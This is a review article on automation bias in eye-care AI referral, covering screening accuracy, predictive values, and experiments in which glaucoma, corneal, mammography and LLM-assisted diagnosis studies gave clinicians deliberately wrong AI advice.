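# Automation Bias and Clinician Trust in AI Referral Decisions in Eye Care

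## AI referral in eye care, and what it means to rely on it too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. In eye care, the recommendation is usually about referral. Software analyses an image of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and advises whether the patient should see a specialist. A clinician who follows that advice when it is wrong may send a healthy person to a hospital clinic or send home someone who needs treatment. A clinician who rejects the advice when it is right can make the same two mistakes.

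Most of this software looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. According to a 2026 overview in Retinal Physician, 589 million adults had diabetes in 2024, and about 30% of adults with diabetes have retinopathy. Treatment works best early, so health services try to examine everyone with diabetes regularly. The world has some 233,000 ophthalmologists, most of them in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries. This shortage is the main reason for using software to do part of the work of reading retinal images.

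### From the image to the specialist

Screening programmes mostly use fundus photographs, colour photographs of the retina at the back of the eye, which staff with no background in eye care can learn to take. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans the layers of the retina in cross-section and picks up swelling that a photograph can miss. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in ten American primary care practices. In 19 patients, OCT showed diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, at the retina's very centre. Expert readers who had only the photographs identified 6 of the 19.

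Who takes the image and who reads it depends on the country. In the English national programme, staff photograph the eye through a dilated pupil, and up to three trained graders read the pictures in sequence. In the United States, which has no such programme, a primary care practice may photograph its own patients and send the files to a remote reading service that returns an answer later. An optometrist with an OCT machine may take the scan, read it and write the referral alone. Primary care doctors seldom read retinal images, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite doctors' discomfort with the task as a reason to automate it.

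A referral decision covers whether to refer the patient, how soon, and to whom. Screening programmes refer patients whose disease is at or above a set severity, which is called referable disease. In the 2018 trial, the threshold was retinopathy worse than mild, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. Urgency also depends on severity. Under the American guidance of the time, people with no or mild retinopathy returned in a year, those with moderate retinopathy returned sooner, and those with anything worse, or with macular oedema, needed immediate evaluation. The software in the trial could report only disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. Someone therefore still had to determine which patients with a positive result needed closer follow-up and which needed a specialist immediately.

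An image is ungradable if the AI or a human grader judges it too poor to give a result. Operators in the trial, who had four hours of training, could try three times to get a usable image, then dilate the pupils with drops and try three more times. Even so, 33 of 852 patients (4%) got no result, and the share is far higher in some clinics. Ten of those 33 had referable disease, so an ungradable image is not even a weak sign that a patient's eyes are healthy.

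AI can enter this route as decision support or as autonomous AI. Decision support advises a clinician, who sees the image and the AI output together, can overrule the AI, and makes the referral decision. Autonomous AI issues the screening result without a clinician reading the image. The 2023 article *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that, unlike with remote reading, the result appears while the patient is still in the practice. The software in the 2018 trial, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

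The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" software selects patients for a specialist and does not make the final diagnosis. It also notes that the manufacturer of IDx-DR takes on contractual liability for its results, which is unusual. Two more systems have since obtained FDA clearance, including AEYE-DS. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of them company staff, reported three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

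Some arrangements fall between autonomous software and decision support. In the model that researchers have evaluated for England, software reads every set of photographs first, and human graders then read all the sets it flags and a random 10% of the rest. The software is in effect autonomous for most of the patients it clears, but it works more like decision support for those it flags, because a grader still decides. A grader can therefore wrongly agree with a false alarm, but can catch a case the software missed only if it falls in the sampled 10%. Retinal Physician reports that Scotland adopted automated triage as early as 2011 and that national programmes elsewhere have mostly not followed.

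### Automation bias, under-reliance and trust

The concept of automation bias came to medicine from aviation. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) traces the term to a 1999 experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft with an unreliable automated aid. Even though they had been warned that the aid could be wrong, they made more errors than students who had no aid. The experimenters distinguished commission errors, which are acting on wrong automated advice, from omission errors, which are missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

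In retinal screening, a commission error usually means an unnecessary referral, and an omission error means a patient with disease is sent home. Omission errors can occur even when the software works as designed, because a system built for diabetic retinopathy isn't meant to detect other diseases. In the 2018 trial, for example, the software flagged only 13 of the 26 patients who had drusen (deposits typical of macular degeneration) or a related thinning of the retina. A doctor who takes "not detected" to mean a healthy eye will miss the other 13.

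Omission may be the more serious problem for screening. The 2019 article *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine classes a case as normal. Newer evidence from breast screening supports this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small and the organisers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop will not carry over to a working clinic.

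Automation complacency, a failure to monitor an automated system, is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs under heavy load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A grader who is paying full attention to the image can still show automation bias by giving the AI's answer more weight than the visible evidence against it.

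Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Goddard calls these rejections "errors of dismissal" and gives the example of clinicians who switch off alarms. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms the human alternative. This may be partly because people penalise algorithms for errors more than they penalise humans. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, applies that premise to business managers, but eye specialists may not behave like managers. Under-reliance also has practical causes, such as an alert that interrupts the work or a clinic with no free appointments.

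Most researchers who study these errors also ask about trust, which is different from reliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour influenced by trust, but also by workload, time and the operator's confidence in their own skill. For example, a grader may distrust the software but still refer the patient because the protocol requires it, and an optometrist may trust the software but still overrule it because one extra referral has minor consequences, while a missed case could end a career.

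Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which they link to misuse, and trust that falls short distrust, which they link to disuse. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether it attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. In AI referral, calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is for the case at hand, so it needs both resolution and specificity. If an optometrist has 90% confidence in every output, that level may be correct on average, but it is probably too high for a photograph blurred by cataract. It is probably too low for advanced retinopathy, since in the 2018 trial the software flagged every patient above a certain grade of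 severity, including all 16 with proliferative disease, the most advanced form.

### Measuring reliance

Studies often treat stated trust, agreement with the AI, and appropriate reliance as the same thing. Stated trust is what clinicians report on a questionnaire. Agreement is the share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches the AI output. Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or decision that the study treats as correct. The basic tally is a two-by-two table of whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it.

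| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician follows, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that the clinician rejects. Each rate is calculated within a row of the table. Agreement is less useful because it adds up the left-hand column, which mixes good decisions with bad.

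Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 patients, and the only choice is whether to refer. A clinician who always follows it is also right 90 times. A second clinician who follows 85 of the 90 right recommendations and 2 of the 10 wrong ones agrees with the AI in 87% of cases and is right 93 times. A third who follows 78 right recommendations and 9 wrong ones also agrees in 87% of cases but is right only 79 times, 11 fewer than the AI alone. An agreement rate of 87% therefore doesn't show whether a clinician did better or worse than the AI.

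Even the over-reliance cell is broader than automation bias, because it includes every case in which a clinician followed wrong advice, whether or not the advice caused the error. For example, the software might clear a patient with early macular oedema, and the optometrist might then send the patient home. This shows automation bias only if the optometrist would have referred the patient without the AI. If the optometrist would have missed the swelling anyway, the AI failed to help but did not change the decision. Researchers therefore need to know what the clinician would have decided unaided.

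Goddard recorded doctors' unaided decisions by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Twenty-six British general practitioners each prescribed for 20 simulated patients, first alone and then with computer advice that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The advice improved the decision in 13.1% of the 520 cases. In 5.2%, a doctor switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one, and only these cases count as automation bias on her measure. Counting every wrong final answer as automation bias would have given 41.7%, about eight times as much.

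The 5.2% can mislead in the other direction, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the advice was right. It amounts to about 27 switches. The advice was wrong in 156 cases, so if all 27 switches followed wrong advice, doctors switched in about 17% of those cases. The doctors were right beforehand only about half the time, which leaves perhaps 79 cases in which wrong advice could have overturned a correct answer. Measured against those cases, the same 27 switches give a rate of roughly a third.

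A more recent experiment used experts' own unaided estimates as its baseline. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task with AI advice two weeks later. Wrong advice overturned a correct earlier estimate at a rate of about 7%, and the researchers cite rates of 6% to 11% from older medical studies. These percentages are hard to apply to a clinic without also knowing how often the advice was wrong.

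Each way of getting a baseline has a drawback. Clinicians who give their own answer before seeing the AI output may defend it more stubbornly than those who see the output from the start, so asking first could understate the bias. Leaving two weeks between the unaided and AI-assisted readings avoids this problem, but people are not perfectly consistent, and some would have changed a correct answer without any AI. Randomising clinicians to work with or without AI deals with both problems, but it measures a difference between groups and cannot identify the individual decisions that the advice changed.

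When a clinician's judgement is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it. The weight of advice is (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate). A clinician who puts the chance of referable disease at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.54 from a 2022 study of general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk, compared with a typical 0.3 for advice in general. The weight measures only influence, so whether a weight of 0.5 is sensible or harmful depends on how good the advice was.

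With autonomous AI, no clinician reads the image, so there is no unaided reading for comparison. The people who rely on the AI are instead those who act on its result: the primary care doctor who passes it on, the specialist who receives the referral, and the patient who decides whether to attend.

### How often a referral is right

Four figures describe the accuracy of a screening test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both start from the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not yet know. Someone with a result in hand needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, or the negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not. These two depend on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested:

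positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. They used a demanding reference standard, in which certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic images and three expert readers at a specialist centre graded them by majority vote. The table applies the two percentages to 1,000 patients at two levels of prevalence.

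| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with referable disease | 100 | 300 |
| True referrals | 87 | 262 |
| Missed patients | 13 | 38 |
| False referrals | 84 | 65 |
| Patients correctly cleared | 816 | 635 |
| Positive predictive value | 51% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 94% |

Roughly half of the referrals are false at 10% prevalence, compared with about 20% at 30% prevalence. Both levels are realistic. In England, 12.2% of the people screened have referable disease. In the 2018 trial, the investigators recruited some patients for their poorly controlled blood sugar to ensure enough cases, and the published counts imply a prevalence of about 32% in that group and 19% among the rest. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across populations, which is only approximately true because severe disease is easier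 to detect than moderate disease.

The 2018 percentages also do not apply to every current product. A 2025 comparison of eight systems on London screening data, summarised in Retinal Physician, found sensitivity for referable disease from 83.7% to 98.7% and false-alarm rates from 4.3% to 61.4% among people with no visible retinopathy.

Overall accuracy is about 90% in both columns of the table, but specialists see only the patients the software refers. In a low-prevalence district, half of those patients have referable disease, compared with four in five in a high-risk diabetes clinic. If experience feeds trust, as Lee and See hold, specialists in the two settings will probably form different opinions of the same software. The 13 or 38 missed cases do nothing to correct those opinions, because the specialists don't see the patients it cleared. Primary care doctors have trouble judging the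 software for a different reason. Most of their results are negative, and an error may surface only years later, if at all.

In the low-prevalence district, a clinician with calibrated trust would therefore trust a negative result almost completely and give a positive one about even odds of being correct. Even odds are still a good reason to see the patient. A clinician there who grew tired of false alarms and discarded all 171 positive results would be right 84 times, almost as often as by following them all, but would leave 87 people with referable disease unexamined. The two-by-two table counts an unnecessary appointment and an untreated eye as one error each. Abràmoff and colleagues weigh them differently, arguing that a false referral exposes nobody to unnecessary treatment because a specialist examines every referred patient before any treatment. A false referral still uses an appointment,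 though, and where specialists are scarce another patient may be waiting for it.

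## Experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice

Over-reliance can only occur when the AI is wrong, which is rare with good software, so researchers can plant errors in the advice themselves. They then know the right answer for every case, control how often and in which direction the advice is wrong, and can have the same clinicians judge the same images without advice. In 2025, two Japanese teams published experiments of this kind with eye doctors, one on glaucoma and one on inflammation of the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. Both teams made the advice wrong 30% of the time.

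### Glaucoma on fundus photographs

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and slowly destroys the field of vision, often with no early symptoms. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025) had 45 ophthalmologists judge 120 fundus photographs twice. The ophthalmologists included experts, who held a specialist qualification and had at least five years' experience, and trainees, who were still working towards the qualification. Thirty photographs showed healthy eyes, and 30 each showed mild, moderate and severe glaucoma. The reference standard for severity was a visual field test, so the doctors had the hard task of inferring from a picture of the nerve how much vision the patient had lost. Guessing at random among the four categories would score 25%.

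In the first round, the doctors had only the photograph and up to 30 seconds to judge it. At least a week later, they saw the same photographs in a new order, each with a grade from a simulated AI that the researchers had described as highly accurate. Each wrong grade was off by one step on the severity scale. The AI called 30% of the healthy eyes mild glaucoma and 30% of the severe cases moderate, and its errors on mild and moderate cases were evenly split between too high and too low.

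Accuracy rose from 48.4% in the first round to 59.6% in the second. In the second round it was 63.9% when the AI was right and 47.9% when the AI was wrong. The table gives the second-round scores by experience.

| Share of answers correct | Trainees, AI right | Trainees, AI wrong | Experts, AI right | Experts, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 66.5% | 41.5% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| Healthy eyes | 84.6% | 51.5% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
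| Mild glaucoma | 55.6% | 37.3% | 49.0% | 42.1% |
| Moderate glaucoma | 55.3% | 39.9% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Severe glaucoma | 70.5% | 37.7% | 66.8% | 51.5% |

Every gap between right and wrong advice was statistically significant for the trainees. For the experts, the gap was not significant in any of the four categories alone, but it was significant across all photographs (P = 0.017). Experts were therefore still affected, though less than trainees.

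Trainees gained 14.2 points between the rounds and experts gained 8.6. Together with the table, these gains imply that trainees started at about 45% and experts at about 51%, and that both groups finished at about 59%. On average, advice from an AI that was wrong three times in ten erased the experts' lead. However, the trainees' results depended more on whether the AI was right. They did better than the experts when its advice was right and much worse when it was wrong.

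Under-reliance was also common, although the experiment was mainly about doctors being misled. When the AI was right, doctors answered correctly 63.9% of the time, which means they rejected correct advice 36% of the time. A doctor who copied every AI verdict would have scored 70% overall, about ten points more than the doctors did.

On average, wrong advice removed the gain from using AI but did not push accuracy below its starting point. Kashiwagi and colleagues found no significant difference between the doctors' scores under wrong advice and their first-round scores. However, that test combined trainees and experts. Trainees scored 41.5% under wrong advice, a little below their implied starting point of 45%, while experts scored 52.7%, a little above theirs. The experts' scores could therefore have offset a real fall among trainees.

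Errors on healthy eyes matter most for referral, because a false diagnosis of glaucoma could send a healthy person to a hospital clinic. Trainees wrongly diagnosed glaucoma in 48.5% of the healthy eyes that the AI had mislabelled, compared with 15.4% of those it had labelled correctly. For experts, the figures were 19.0% and 10.3%. The correct and incorrect labels were on different photographs, so the mislabelled eyes may have looked more suspicious. The smaller gap among experts suggests that this explains only part of the trainees' 33-point gap, though difficult photographs may well be harder for trainees to judge than for experts. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only nine mislabelled healthy eyes and the trainees' scores on them varied widely (the standard deviation was 35 points), but the results suggest that wrong AI advice could lead junior doctors to make unnecessary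 referrals.

The experiment provides much less evidence about missed disease. The simulated AI classified only four or five glaucomatous eyes as healthy, all of them mild cases, and the published results combine these with the mild cases it classified as moderate. The results therefore can't show how often a false all-clear led a doctor to miss glaucoma.

### Conflicting figures in the glaucoma results

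Doctors took an average of 9.0 seconds to answer in the second round, down from 10.8 in the first. They took longer when the AI was wrong (9.3 seconds) than when it was right (8.5 seconds). Some may have noticed that the AI's advice did not fit the photograph, although harder photographs would also slow them down.

Several of the published times contradict each other. The text reports that trainees took 8.4 seconds in the first round and 11.4 in the second, but calls this a speed-up. The averages for all doctors make sense only if those two numbers are swapped, and even then the trainees saved 3.0 seconds, not the reported 2.4. The delay under wrong advice is 0.8 seconds for all doctors but 1.64 for experts and 1.32 for trainees, and an overall average should not be smaller than the figures for both groups. The abstract gives P = 0.003 for this delay, but the body of the paper gives 0.001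 and uses 0.003 for a comparison of the doctors' own right and wrong answers. It's reasonable to accept that doctors slowed down slightly, but not to rely on the exact size of the delay or which group slowed down more.

The questionnaire has a similar problem. In the published table, 27.8% of experts and 15.4% of trainees reported that the AI strongly influenced their decisions, but according to the text, trainees felt more influenced. The labels on that row are probably swapped, because its "expert" percentages correspond to whole numbers of people in a group of 18 and its "trainee" percentages to whole numbers in a group of 26, while the other two rows fit 26 experts and 18 trainees. With the labels corrected, 83% of trainees and 69% of experts reported a mild or strong influence, which fits the accuracy results.

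Kashiwagi and colleagues report a "rate of improvement" of 24.9% for trainees and 9.7% for experts. These figures very likely measure the gap between scores with right and wrong advice, not a gain over the first round, because they almost exactly match the gaps in the table above. None of these conflicts affects the accuracy scores, which are consistent with one another.

### From severity grades to referrals

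The doctors saw every photograph twice, and no control group did so without AI. If a second look helps, part of the 11-point gain came from practice, and the comparison with the first round understates the harm from wrong advice, because the doctors would have improved without that advice.

Describing the system as highly accurate probably also increased reliance on it. A clinic might introduce a real product in the same way, but staff who used it every day would have some chance to discover that it was wrong in three cases out of ten. The 30-second limit probably mattered less than having only the photograph to work from, since doctors used only about a third of the time on average. In a clinic they could also measure the pressure in the eye, test the visual field or look at an OCT scan, and any of these could show that the AI was wrong.

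Most importantly, the doctors graded severity rather than deciding whether to refer. A doctor who calls moderate glaucoma severe makes an error in this experiment but would probably refer the patient either way, perhaps with a different urgency. Of the 36 wrong verdicts, 22 or 23 concerned severity alone. Three-quarters of the photographs showed glaucoma, a far higher proportion than an optometrist or a screening programme would see. Doctors who expect disease in most cases may be more willing to accept a false alarm, so the trainees' error rate on healthy eyes could be lower where most eyes are healthy.

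### Infection or immune disease of the cornea

Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, studied a choice between two treatments. Keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, can come from an infection or from the patient's own immune system. Steroid drops help the immune kind but can worsen an infection, so the doctor needs to know the cause before prescribing. This is not a referral decision, and the images show the front of the eye. But the experiment has separate before-and-after scores for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, which makes the effect of wrong advice easier to isolate than in the glaucoma study.

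Twenty-three ophthalmologists classified 60 photographs, half showing infectious disease and half immune disease, first alone and then with the output of a real system called CorneAI. Seven were corneal specialists, seven were board-certified non-specialists, and nine were residents with less than four years in the field. CorneAI had classified all 60 photographs correctly, and the researchers altered its output for 18 of them.

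Overall accuracy was similar without the AI (75.2%) and with it (75.9%) because a gain and a loss cancelled out. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden both effects.

| Share of answers correct | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corneal specialists | 91% | 96% | 60% | 53% |
| Other board-certified ophthalmologists | 80% | 92% | 59% | 30% |
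| Residents | 79% | 89% | 53% | 33% |
| All 23 doctors | 83% | 92% | 56% | 38% |

The three groups' scores with correct advice are averages of the published results for six diseases. The 59% for board-certified ophthalmologists is probably a misprint for 56%, which fits both the disease-level results and the combined figures. The disease-level results contain a clearer error. They list the score for all doctors on fungal infections with wrong advice as 15.9%, which repeats the score for bacterial infections. The three groups' scores imply that the fungal figure should be about 59%.

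Maehara and colleagues report that when the AI's advice was wrong, the overall accuracy of the 16 non-specialists fell from 54.5% before they saw it to 31.6% after. There were only two possible answers, so every incorrect answer in these cases agreed with the AI. Non-specialists gave the AI's wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing it, but they had given the same answer 45% of the time on their own, so the advice can account for only the 23-point difference. At least 42% of their correct first answers therefore became incorrect. The comparable figure in Goddard's experiment with general practitioners was roughly a third.

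The corneal specialists' accuracy fell by seven percentage points with the wrong advice, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). Maehara and colleagues conclude that the advice did not mislead them, but seven specialists are too few to show that. The drop was nine fewer correct answers out of 126, which could be chance or a modest real effect. On fungal infections, their accuracy fell from 81% to 57%, though this is based on only 21 answers.

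Still, the specialists responded differently from their colleagues, and the researchers attribute this to superior diagnostic skill. The scores only partly support that explanation. On the 18 cases with wrong advice, the specialists were six points more accurate than the non-specialists when unaided, but more than 20 points more accurate after seeing the advice. When the AI was right, both groups had a net gain equal to just over half of their initially incorrect answers, so the specialists weren't simply ignoring it. When it was wrong, the specialists had a net loss of 12% of their initially correct answers, compared with 42% for the non-specialists. This is close to calibrated trust, although the comparison is rough because the specialists made so few errors initially.

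The researchers put the wrong advice on the cases where the two diseases look most alike, which probably made it more persuasive. Non-specialists scored 54.5% on those cases unaided, where guessing would give 50%, and a doctor who is close to guessing has good reason to defer to a system that is usually right. Maehara and colleagues acknowledge that they could have placed the errors at random, but argue that real clinics see many such difficult cases. A real system's errors might well fall on difficult cases too, although CorneAI had made no errors on this set.

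The overall result also depends heavily on the choice of a 30% error rate. Doctors gained 8.8 points where the AI was right and lost 18.1 where it was wrong, so the two effects cancel at an error rate of about 33%. The researchers put CorneAI's accuracy in clinical use at 86%. At that accuracy, the same gains and losses would leave doctors about five points better off than without the AI.

This estimate assumes that doctors treat each piece of advice the same way however often the system is wrong, which is doubtful. Two of the researchers first tried the experiment on themselves with half of the advice wrong and stopped trusting the system altogether, so they chose an error rate of 30%. If visible errors reduce trust, a system that is wrong one time in 20 may mislead doctors less often overall but be more likely to mislead them each time it is wrong.

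### Comparison with mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar test in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asking 27 breast radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from a purported AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

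These gaps are far larger than those in the glaucoma experiment, but the radiologists never rated the mammograms without AI, and some of the 12 may have been difficult anyway. The differences by experience are easier to compare. When the AI exaggerated the suspicion of cancer, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other groups. Similarly, the trainees in Japan were the ones who accepted glaucoma labels on healthy eyes.

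The British mammogram experiment used errors that a commercial AI system had actually made. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose 14 cancers that the software had failed to flag and 14 cancer-free cases that it had wrongly flagged. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read the cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. With AI, they overlooked more of the cancers that it had missed.

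On the cancer-free cases that the AI had flagged, these readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the false alarms did not mislead them. The reason for the rise is unclear, though a second look at the same cases may have helped. On the missed cancers, eye tracking recorded fewer fixations per second when the AI was present (0.44 compared with 0.47). The difference is small, but it would fit with readers searching less thoroughly when the software had marked nothing. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little previous exposure to this kind of AI, so more familiar users might behave differently.

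### Does experience protect?

Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice in both eye experiments, but years in practice may matter less than knowledge of the particular disease. In the corneal study, the board-certified ophthalmologists averaged 7.4 years' experience and the residents 2.9, yet the board-certified group lost at least as much accuracy. Only the corneal specialists maintained their accuracy, but they also had the most experience (14.7 years on average), so the study can't fully separate the effect of years in practice from that of specialist knowledge.

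In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) showed 50 British GPs pictures of skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised the GPs' diagnostic accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only about 10% of them correctly disagreed when the advice was wrong. GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

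Inexperienced doctors are more vulnerable to wrong AI advice partly because they change their minds more readily. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, a retinal study that used an accurate AI, reported in December 2025 that trainees revised 75.4% of the decisions that conflicted with the AI's top suggestion, while experts revised 42.6%. This readiness helps trainees when the software is right, which is most of the time.

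Experience seems to protect best against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, nine readers assessed the same 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. This is weak evidence because each group had so few readers, but it fits the experts' much smaller losses on mislabelled healthy eyes.

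Experience may protect less against missed disease. The highly experienced British mammography readers withstood the AI's false alarms but missed many of the cancers it had missed. A false alarm points to a particular spot that an expert can check and reject, but when the software marks nothing, the expert has to keep searching the whole image unaided. If the same is true of retinal images, experienced staff would catch many unnecessary referrals but would be a weaker safeguard against omission errors. Neither Japanese experiment can test this. The glaucoma study had only four or five false all-clears, and the corneal study had none, since every eye in it was diseased.

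Both studies also tested only ophthalmologists, but optometrists, screening graders and primary care doctors often make the referral decisions. Many of them are probably more like the non-specialists in the corneal study than the specialists. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) tested optometrists in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, but the AI's advice was ambiguous rather than plainly wrong.

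### Does training protect?

If specific knowledge helps clinicians reject wrong advice, teaching them about AI might help too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six recommendations.

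Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

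The trial was randomised and both groups diagnosed the same six cases, so case difficulty can't explain the difference between them, though it might in the glaucoma and mammography studies. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial shows that 20 hours of it did not make doctors immune to flawed recommendations, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed recommendations left doctors worse off than having no help. Diagnosing a written case is a different task from reading a retinal image. A doctor can check a written argument against the facts of the case more easily than an unexplained verdict on a photograph.

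*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a follow-up trial that tested whether a warning at the moment of decision would help doctors already trained in AI. The 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light indicating how reliable the recommendation was for that case. The group that saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

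Even trained doctors therefore had room to improve, and information about the system's reliability helped them. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it doesn't show their separate effects. The rating matters more for calibrated trust, because doctors can use it to see which recommendations need a closer look. It came from three other language models, which each assessed the recommendation. A clinic with a single retinal AI system would need some other independent check to produce a similar signal.

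## Experiments on explanations, image overlays and ambiguous AI outputs

Besides reliability ratings, another way to help clinicians catch errors is to show how the AI reached its answer. In eye care, researchers have coloured scans to mark what the AI detected, highlighted the parts of a photograph that most affected its output, listed the measurements behind a recommendation, and displayed the AI's confidence.

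Each of these could make advice more persuasive without making clinicians better at judging it. An explanation improves reliance if it widens the gap between how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose clinicians accept 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. If an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 70%, clinicians follow the AI more often, but the gap is still 20 percentage points, so they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their overall accuracy would still rise if the AI were usually right, so a better score with explanations doesn't prove that the explanations helped clinicians spot errors.

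### Segmentation overlays on OCT scans

The system that Carmichael and colleagues tested in 2021 and reported on in 2024 has two parts. The first colours each slice of an OCT scan to show features such as fluid or scar tissue, producing a segmentation overlay. The second calculates a probability for each possible diagnosis from the coloured scan, so the overlay is a step in the calculation rather than a justification added afterwards.

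Thirty optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London each diagnosed 30 cases from OCT scans, retinal photographs and basic clinical details. Ten cases came with no AI output, ten with a bar chart of the AI's probabilities, and ten with both the bar chart and the overlay. The researchers matched the three sets for diagnosis and difficulty, and chose cases so that the AI was wrong in 20% and ambiguous in 40%, meaning it gave a high probability to more than one diagnosis. The system really produced these outputs, unlike the falsified advice in the Japanese experiments, but wrong and ambiguous outputs are much rarer in practice.

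The reference standard was an ophthalmologist's diagnosis from an in-person examination. The optometrists agreed with it in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the AI diagnosis, and 68% with both the AI diagnosis and the overlay. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in only 70% of the cases, so giving it any weight was likely to make the optometrists less accurate. With a normal mix of patients, the AI would be right far more often, and overall agreement could easily be higher with AI than without it. Separate results for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong are more informative than the overall scores.

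| Answers out of 300 | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and overlay |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, optometrist right | 199 | 174 |
| AI right, optometrist wrong | 11 | 36 |
| AI wrong, optometrist right | 25 | 30 |
| AI wrong, optometrist repeated its error | 58 | 53 |
| AI wrong, optometrist made a different error | 7 | 7 |

The article's abstract gives the share of wrong AI outputs as 20%, but by these counts it is 30%, or three cases in each set of ten. Presumably the leading diagnosis was also wrong in one of the ambiguous cases.

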